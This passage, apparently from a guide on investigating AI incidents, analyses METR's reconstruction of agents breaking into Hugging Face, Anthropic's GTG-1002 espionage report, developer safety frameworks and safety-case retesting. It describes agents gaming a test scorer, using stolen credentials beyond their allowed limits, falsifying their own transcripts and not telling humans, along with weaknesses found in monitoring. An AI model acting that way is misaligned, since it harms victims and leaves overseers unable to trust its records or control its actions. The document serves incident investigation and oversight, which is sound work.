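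For each step, the investigator should note who or what chose it, what carried it out, and which record shows this. A workable rule is to attribute the choice to a person if they ordered that particular step, and to the AI if the model selected it, even if a person set the overall goal. Ordinary software doesn't choose steps in this sense, because it would do the same thing whoever started it. Many steps therefore need separate entries for who or what chose them and what carried them out. For example, if an agent decides to search a network and starts a standard scanning program, the agent chose the search and the program carried it out.

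Whether an agent or a program it started took an action can affect the timeline. METR found a message on the board that a small background program had sent about three and a half hours after the last recorded action of the agent that started the program. The message alone is not enough to determine whether the agent was still running, with the end of its transcript missing, or had stopped while the program carried on.

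The name on a message is also weak evidence of who wrote it. Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and one agent wrote that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. To attribute each of the others, METR had to find where an agent had written it in a transcript. Similarly, the name on a chatbot account is weak evidence of who used it when several people have access.

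A timeline gives the order of events but not their causes. One framework for analysing incidents with AI agents divides the causes into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in its context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding what the user asked for. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this.

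The Hugging Face attack had causes of all three kinds. One system factor was training, since an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The context included tasks that nobody could solve and a shared server that let agents see one another's activity. The cognitive factor was a false belief about how OpenAI would score the test. Fixing one of these could leave the other two in place.

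### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, is the best-known attempt to determine how much of an attack an AI carried out and how much its users did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

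Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation, such as approving the move from exploring a network to breaking in. According to the report, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

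The evidence Anthropic published consists mainly of a description of each phase of the attack, with the roles of Claude and the human operators, and a diagram of the attackers' set-up. The company named no victims, released no logs, and left out the technical indicators, such as network addresses, that security companies normally publish so that others can look for the same attackers. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but outsiders could not check its account.

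Security researchers disputed how much was new. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others, including Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the attackers had relied on existing tools, and compared Claude with hacking toolkits that have long automated parts of an attack. These objections do not show that Anthropic's account is false. Tentler's doubt rests on experience with the models rather than evidence from the case, and a well-funded group may have put more effort into its set-up than most users do.

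The 80 to 90% figure is harder to defend, because the report does not explain how Anthropic calculated it. Suppose an operation consists of 1,000 network requests and five human decisions. Humans would account for about half a percent of the actions, but nothing would have happened without their decisions. A simple scanning program would also get a very high share by this count. Unless Anthropic counted the work of ordinary tools separately, the figure may credit Claude with some of it. The figure is therefore evidence that the attackers delegated a great deal of labour, but it does not establish that they had no other way to do the work.

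A more useful account would have listed each step, with a sample of the log entries supporting it and a note of whether Claude, an operator or an existing tool had chosen the step and carried it out. If publishing this was too risky, Anthropic could have shown it to an outside investigator in confidence.

### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

Far more evidence is public about the attack on Hugging Face, which began with a flawed test. To pass a task in ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that around 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been assigned one of these targets.

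Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI was not checking their transcripts for how they obtained the flag. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent the next days trying to deceive the scorer they expected.

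The agents organised this work to a surprising degree. One agent with an unusually large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents persuaded those near the end of their budgets to try risky experiments, which could make an agent fail its own task but might yield information for the rest. Agents also reserved shared resources and vetoed one another's plans. The vetoes weren't always an effective check. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when it received no objections.

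The table assigns the main steps, based on METR's reconstruction. Times are in UTC, and some are approximate.

| When | Step | Who or what was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of its experiments and launches tens of thousands of agents | People |
| 8 July, evening | An agent starts the main message board on the package repository | An agent, using software that did not keep its users apart |
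| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and shares them | An agent, after somebody had left the credentials exposed |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to hand over data it should not share | An agent, exploiting a weakness in ordinary software |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and others spread through the company's systems | Agents |
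| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators | Probably an external process; METR does not know which |
| 13 July | Hugging Face revokes the remaining access | People |

By early on 12 July, agents had reached several private database records and private repositories of code and data. At the peak on 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. The attack then declined, largely because so many agents stopped at once, before Hugging Face had shut any of them out. An assessor should therefore treat the agents' progress up to that point as a lower bound on what they could have done, because nobody knows how far they would have got with another day.

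Hugging Face's records provide a partial check. Its analysts recovered around 17,600 actions by the attackers, which the technology site TechSpot dates to 9 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same number of actions but puts them within two and a half days. In METR's timeline, an agent first found credentials on 10 July, though one had identified a restricted dataset on the site the day before. The accounts may use different starting points. An investigator with access to both sets of logs could check this by matching individual actions.

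### What the agents were after

The first public explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, and The Decoder still reported this in July. METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked fits the timeline better. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but thought they lacked a way to make them look legitimate.

METR also had AI systems label the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. Interest in the scorer was cited by 97 agents, getting solutions or records of earlier attempts by 89, and helping other agents by 21. When the AI systems had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%.

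The ranking in those numbers is uncertain. Almost all the agents expressed both of the leading interests, so the ranking depends on which one an AI system labeled as the main one, and METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. METR also considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could want records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer. The safest reading is that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. There is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face for its own sake. One agent chose on ethical grounds not to restart or delete the company's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials.

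The evidence that no person directed the attack is stronger, because it rests on the instructions as well as the agents' reasoning, and the instructions excluded what the agents did. Once on the board, however, agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. About a quarter of the 100 agents cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

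### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the investigation. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits changed the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

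For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. These partly overlapped with the earlier ones and brought the total to about 1,300. This time METR sampled 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the responsible agent for another six. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity but recorded only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts were missing small parts.

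This sampling method is worth copying because it gives a numerical estimate of how much evidence may be missing and, if the list of messages is complete, doesn't require trusting whoever chose the transcripts. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own transcripts, so a report after four days would have left out one of the most important facts about the evidence.

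### What weakened the findings

OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained that it started the period when a model first gained administrator access to the package repository and ended it with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are defensible for a report on one attack, but they leave out the improvised message boards that OpenAI's staff had seen since May and the further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the full extent of the damage. An assessor who wanted to know the most these agents could do would probably start with the events after 13 July.

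Because METR lacked access to the research model, it had to infer causes from transcripts. With access, it could have repeated the test with solvable tasks, or without a shared server, and checked whether the agents still cheated. Its account of how impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating is convincing, but no experiment supports it.

The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the three investigators could read in six days along with the transcripts. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that about 5% of the attackers had run on. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

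The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Those agents were also attackers, so a human investigator would be unlikely to accept their approval as an excuse.

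Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) goes further and treats the investigation as a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI, which in his view fell short. That seems too strong, because METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, and most of the errors it describes look like poor judgement rather than sabotage. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have been a simple precaution, since that model would have been less likely to share the attackers' habits.

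Falsified entries affected roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case, the agent that started the message board. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR found only small tests, and argues that if agents had falsified records without leaving a trace, some halfway attempts should have turned up too. This is reasonable but assumes the AI analysts would have noticed them.

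A transcript is not a neutral record if the agent it describes can alter it. METR's *Updates* summarises an October 2026 post arguing that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as any other critical security system. Later that month, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of trying to defeat it. An investigator should therefore look for records that the agents could not reach, such as the victim's server logs, before relying on a transcript for an important step.

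### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics who discussed the report online focused on OpenAI's control over it. OpenAI set the dates, limited the questions and redacted the text, and it could also end the arrangement, refuse access after the next incident or stop providing free use of its models. These critics argue that nobody in most industries would call such an investigation independent, and that OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside review without submitting to one. Some thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it learned that important events happened outside the agreed dates.

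METR answers part of this in the report. The agreement allowed it from the outset to describe the scope and terms of its work, so readers can see the limits. METR also vouches that every important redaction is marked, points to the thousand or so unredacted transcripts and OpenAI's willingness to answer questions, and considers the exercise an excellent precedent. METR says its general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose those that remain. Here it disclosed the most awkward one, its worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies.

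The published text seems candid. It documents an attack by hundreds of agents on another company and falsified records inside OpenAI's tests. Cotra was also free to tell Axios that relying on stronger barriers around test environments is a "losing battle". METR's freedom to describe limitations seems to have given it some leverage. After the first visit, METR offered to proceed with the data it had if it could state clearly what was missing, and OpenAI accepted. When METR warned in the next draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI assembled the larger set.

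Still, disclosure does not remove OpenAI's control. The redacted material includes some context about how the research model was trained and used, which is directly relevant to whether other models might behave the same way. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report had more than a hundred, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest. The critics are right that this was not independent in the way aviation investigations are. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and probably would not have known about the falsified entries.

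Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. The same three people could then do the same work, but the company would no longer decide which dates they examined or what they published.

### What METR says investigators need

METR had set out its own standard in July, shortly before it went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants outside researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at several companies in a report published in May.

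Most of METR's questions about the agents' conduct reappeared in its agreement with OpenAI. The July list also includes questions about which safeguards were active and what caused the behaviour. Others are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it.

The table compares the access METR asked for in July with what it got at OpenAI.

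| Access METR considers necessary | What it had in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
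| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

For a more thorough investigation, METR would like ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and train again to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests could help investigators distinguish causes that they can't tell apart from transcripts. If an agent trained without the collaborative tasks still joined a message board, those tasks would be a less likely explanation. But the tests require a developer's computers and data, and retraining a large model can be very expensive, so investigators might have to use smaller models, whose results may not carry over to the large one.

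METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one can first give the public the basic facts. The Hugging Face report fits that description. But a company may lose interest after the narrower investigation, and the full one requires that the model, the training data and the original environment still exist. Whoever agrees to a quick first report should therefore get a commitment to preserve all three until the full investigation is finished.

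## The existing frameworks for evaluating dangerous capabilities

By this stage, investigators should have a list of steps that the AI system took or helped with. To find out whether it was capable of them, they must decide what ability each step required and how well a system must perform to count as having that ability. Developers and governments have already written frameworks for judging capabilities. These are meant for deciding how much protection a model needs, usually before release, but investigators can borrow four things from them: a definition of the capability, a threshold (the level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required), a set of tests, and a record of what the developer claimed before the incident.

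The record is the hardest of these to replace. Investigators can write their own definitions and run new tests, but they can't find out what a company believed before an attack if nobody wrote it down. Once the attack is public, the people involved may have reasons to misremember what they expected.

### The developers' own policies

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All are voluntary. The table paraphrases their main terms and gives one cyber and one biological threshold for each company that has them.

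| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
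| Cyber threshold | None | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biological threshold | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": the model gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
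| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| New evaluation after an incident | No stated duty | Mainly tied to new models and major changes in deployment | No firm duty; incidents "may" lead to an updated assessment |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the GTG-1002 group used Claude for most of the work in its espionage campaign. The company instead sets out tiers for cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53.

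OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In May, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. This one has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out because OpenAI had decided that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that society's need to respond to persuasive AI does not relieve the company of its own responsibility. An assessor who read only the better-known Preparedness Framework could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no policy on manipulation.

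All three companies set their thresholds far above the scale of most real incidents. A chatbot helping one gunman choose ammunition would fall far below what these policies call "severe" or "catastrophic" harm. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for significant but not severe harm, though it applies only to misalignment and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An assessor in the Florida case can model their method on these frameworks but would have to write the definition and the threshold from scratch.

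The companies also use different baselines to measure a model's contribution. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline makes sense for a safety policy, because otherwise each new model would raise the baseline and make the next model's contribution look small. But it is wrong for assessing an incident, because the suspect could have used any tool available at the time, including another company's chatbot.

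There may be no earlier assessment to consult. Google DeepMind promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. If an attack like the one in July came from a research model that Google used only internally, investigators might find that nobody had assessed the model's hacking skills against the threshold.

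Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous one. If an incident happened because someone had switched off a filter, the next report should mention it. But the company could comply without running any new tests.

### What a company's verdict on a threshold means

Each company judges its own models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the new lower level but criticises the company's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's promises don't commit it to much, because it generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

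A capability verdict may also be weaker evidence for an investigator than it seems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level, which is above "High". OpenAI based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise is a good rule for choosing safeguards, but a developer's inability to rule out a capability is not evidence that the model caused an incident.

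*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met a threshold for AI research because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Roughly, a company reaches this threshold when AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Citing the filing as proof of what a current model can do would therefore be a misreading.

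Outside reviewers can disagree with the developer too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An assessor should therefore ask for the test results on which a verdict is based.

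The wording of a threshold can change between the claim and the incident. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. It revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for AI research in April and July of that year. The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current version commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Investigators need the version in force on the day of the incident, which for the GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025 is version 2.2.

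### Public frameworks

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires each signatory to write its own framework, so the chapter provides more of a procedure than a set of thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework could contain. In this example, the company always assesses four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not reached.

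METR's sample cyber tier is more precise than anything in the table above. A model reaches it if, with good elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The Code doesn't prescribe this figure, and METR stresses that the example is not its view of an ideal framework. For biological weapons, the example describes the general risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is too vague to test without further work.

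Under the Code, the company decides whether a model has reached a tier, although the AI Office can check by running its own evaluation. The Code also comes closest to requiring a new evaluation after an incident. In METR's example, the company repeats its full assessment whenever the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk change materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If a company had assumed that its agents could not reach the open internet and one of them then did, it would have to repeat the assessment. It probably would not have to if the incident was an example of a risk it had already described and accepted.

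The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a looser approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its draft guidance known as AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, has seven objectives, ranging from anticipating misuse to responding to information about it after release. It has appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, but it sets no threshold for either and lets each developer decide how much risk to accept. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to repeat an evaluation after an incident. An assessor can use it mainly as an outside standard of what a careful developer would have considered.

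Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have each tested models before release with the developers' agreement, particularly for hacking and for chemical and biological knowledge. They publish findings but do not certify models as safe, so there is no official cyber or biological pass mark to compare an incident with. Neither has a standing duty to retest a model after an incident.

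Their comparisons between models may help investigators more. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models on the same tests. Such results give investigators a first indication of whether a weaker or freely available model could have done the same job.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Most of these thresholds describe only what a model can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) groups its evidence under three headings that together cover a whole event. "Means" covers threat capability, or the harmful actions that agents could take. "Motive" covers propensity, or whether agents might attempt those actions. "Opportunity" covers safeguards, or whether an attempt could succeed despite them.

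METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

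The attack on Hugging Face four months later doesn't quite match the prediction, because OpenAI had deliberately launched the agents involved and knew they were running.

The headings are still useful because they apply beyond the scenario METR chose them for. In the July attack, the agents' hacking skills were the means, their interest in the scorer was the motive, and the shared server and exposed credentials gave them the opportunity. If OpenAI had kept the agents apart, the same skills and motive would probably not have produced a joint attack.

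In a misuse case, the user supplies the motive, so the assessor needs to know how often the model complies with requests like the one in the logs. That rate depends heavily on how the user phrases the request.

The report is less useful as evidence about any one company. METR let participants withdraw silently until they had approved the release of their private information, and let them redact or anonymise details. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. These compromises were reasonable for a pilot project, but an investigator can't use the published report to establish what, say, OpenAI's best internal model could do in March.

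### What each kind of test can show

Testers use different methods in different domains, and each method can support only certain conclusions about a real event.

| Type of test | Mostly used for | What it can show about an event | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Biology and chemistry | Whether the model knew enough to give useful answers | Whether the user could act on them |
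| Hacking exercises | Cyber | Whether the model had a particular skill that the attack required | Whether it could combine that skill with others |
| Simulated networks | Cyber | Whether it could get from a first foothold to its goal | Whether the real network had the same weaknesses and defenders |
| Laboratory trials | Biology | Whether people do better at practical work with the model than without it | Whether this suspect, with other skills and equipment, did better |
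| Long autonomous tasks | AI research and loss of control | Whether the model could keep working towards a goal for hours or days | Whether it would pursue a harmful goal unprompted |

Question sets cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but their results are easy to misread, because a score may overstate a model's knowledge if the questions were in its training data. When the chat logs survive, an investigator can often skip the general question set and ask an expert whether the answers in the logs were correct. A question set is more useful when the replies are missing, as they reportedly were in the Brazilian case, because it can at least show what information the chatbot was likely to have.

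Each hacking exercise in ExploitGym tests whether an agent can exploit one specified weakness, whereas the attack on Hugging Face required agents to combine several skills, including recognising what the exposed credentials gave access to and sharing the results. An agent that failed its assigned exercise would have scored zero on it, even if it was running code on another company's servers at the time.

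Simulated networks come closer to a real attack because the agent has to get through several stages. But the designers decide in advance which weaknesses exist, and real attacks often depend on somebody's carelessness. A simulation of Hugging Face might make the attack look impossible if it left out the exposed credentials, and would make it look too easy if it put them in an obvious place.

In a laboratory trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, and ask both groups to do practical work. This is the most direct way to find out whether the model's advice helps people with physical tasks. The researchers use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, so applying the results to the real materials requires an argument that success would carry over. Such trials are also slow, so their results often describe models that people no longer use.

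Testers often grade long tasks by how much time a human expert would need, as METR does in its eight-hour tier. This is a convenient but rough measure of difficulty. Checking thousands of files for a password is tedious and might take a person all day, but an agent could do it in minutes. A task that takes an expert an hour might require a phone call, which the agent may be unable to make. An assessor should therefore compare the incident with tasks that involve similar steps, not only with tasks of the same length.

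In all these tests, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model that performs a step under the conditions of the incident has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that only seven of twelve developers' policies cover elicitation. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason before it answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

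### Tracing an incident through a safety case

In a safety case, a developer writes down each step of its argument that a model is safe, including why the test results support that conclusion, which a list of scores doesn't show. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first identifies risk models, which are accounts of who might use the model to cause harm and how. It uses these to derive proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for real cyberattacks. It then sets the test conditions and reports the results.

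Suppose that a developer fills in the template for a new chatbot, and that the part about inexperienced attackers reads as follows:

1. The chatbot does not have capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer has identified all the serious ways in which it could. They include helping a technically able non-specialist break into an organisation, and carrying out an attack on its own.
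3. If the chatbot fails a certain set of 20 hacking exercises, it cannot give the non-specialist significant help.
4. The developer ran the exercises under conditions at least as favourable as those a real attacker would have.
5. The chatbot failed all 20.

A few months later, an office worker with some programming experience breaks into a hospital's booking system and shuts it down for a week. The logs show the chatbot carried out the steps he couldn't do himself. If the developer had counted such an attack as unacceptable, claim 1 is false.

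Claim 5 is still true, since it only records what happened in the tests. The mistake must be in claims 2, 3 or 4, and investigators can narrow it down by rerunning the 20 exercises with the tools, instructions and time that the office worker had.

If the chatbot now passes, claim 4 was wrong. This is the most damaging result for the developer, because the developer probably used similar conditions to test whether the chatbot could attack on its own. The incident didn't involve an autonomous attack, but the evidence that the chatbot can't carry one out would then be weak as well.

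If the chatbot fails again, claim 3 is probably the one that is wrong, because the exercises do not measure the kind of help that mattered. Perhaps they all required finding a weakness, whereas the office worker already knew of one and needed help using it. The developer then needs exercises that better measure help to inexperienced attackers. It can keep its conclusion about autonomous attacks if it based that conclusion on different exercises.

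Claim 2 fails if the office worker used the chatbot in a way the developer had not considered, for example to impersonate a manager and talk a staff member into giving him access. The hacking exercises may still be good tests of hacking, but the developer has to add a new branch to the argument.

The event might also refute none of the claims. The office worker might have managed just as well with a search engine, or the developer might have defined an unacceptable risk as something much worse than a week without a booking system. The second defence is acceptable only if the developer wrote the definition down beforehand. The developer would have to notify the authorities before these questions were settled under Ortega's proposal, which treats any event that weakens a claim as an incident.

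Adding a filter would not repair this safety case, because the developer argued that the chatbot was unable to help, and a filter doesn't change what the chatbot is able to do. The developer would have to argue instead that the chatbot has the capability but the safeguards stop people from using it, and support that argument with tests of the safeguards.

Real safety arguments can be much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the eighth is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. If investigators found that one of these models had hidden a sophisticated piece of sabotage from Anthropic's monitoring, they would start with the first claim. The eighth might be unaffected unless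 someone had trained the model to carry out the sabotage. Separating the claims helps investigators decide where to begin, although it doesn't establish that the argument is sound.

### From a general level to a particular event

The frameworks share a weakness in incident investigations. Developers designed them to rate how dangerous a model is in general, whereas investigators have to explain one threat path in the system as it was configured during the incident.

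A model can be well below a capability threshold and still be necessary to an attack. If an attack has eight steps and the model can perform only one, the model is by any sensible measure far from being able to carry out the attack. But if the attacker could manage the other seven steps and not that one, the attack would have failed without the model. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model far above the threshold contributed a lot, when it may only have written an email.

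The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a step once in a hundred tries would look harmless under METR's sample tier, which requires success half the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Agents that share what they learn, as those in July did, may do even better, and a framework that tests one agent at a time doesn't measure this.

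An assessor therefore has to turn the general threshold into a question about the case. Applying Google DeepMind's cyber threshold to the Hugging Face attack would require a judgement about expected harm on a severe scale across all the attacks that a model might assist. A narrower question would be about agents running on OpenAI's research model that were allowed to install software and shared a message board with hundreds of others. The assessor would ask whether such agents could get from the exposed credentials to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers in about 30 hours, which is roughly how long the agents in the attack took.

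## Testing the system again for the capability in question

To test directly for the capability shown in the July attack on Hugging Face, evaluators can put the same model back into the same conditions and count how often its agents get as far as they did in the attack. They can then change the conditions one at a time to see which ones mattered.

### From threat path to test plan

The procedure has six steps:

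1. Turn each step of the threat path into a task with a clear result. For the Hugging Face attack, one task could give an agent a mixed set of credentials and check whether it recognises which ones still work.
2. Build a further task that covers the whole path from start to finish.
3. Before the first run, write down what counts as success, how many runs there will be, and how much time and computing each run gets.
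4. Run the incident configuration unchanged.
5. Change one thing, repeat the runs, and change it back before changing anything else.
6. Read transcripts of successful and failed runs, because a score can be wrong in either direction.

Testers need both single-step tasks and tasks that cover the whole attack. If an attack has eight steps and an agent completes each one nine times out of ten, multiplying the rates gives a 43% chance of completing all eight. The real figure could be higher, since an agent that fails at one step may find a way around it, or lower, if a small early mistake ruins the later steps. Only a run of the whole attack measures these effects. When such a run fails, the single-step tasks help testers find where the agent has difficulty.

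Writing down the number of runs in advance guards against the common temptation to stop once the results match expectations. A tester who expects the model to fail may stop after five failures, while one who expects it to succeed may keep going until it does.

If the exact model no longer exists or the developer won't provide it, testers can use the most similar model available. If that model succeeds, the result is still evidence that the original had the capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that the original lacked it.

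The table shows what testers could change in the Hugging Face case.

| What to change | What testers want to know | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
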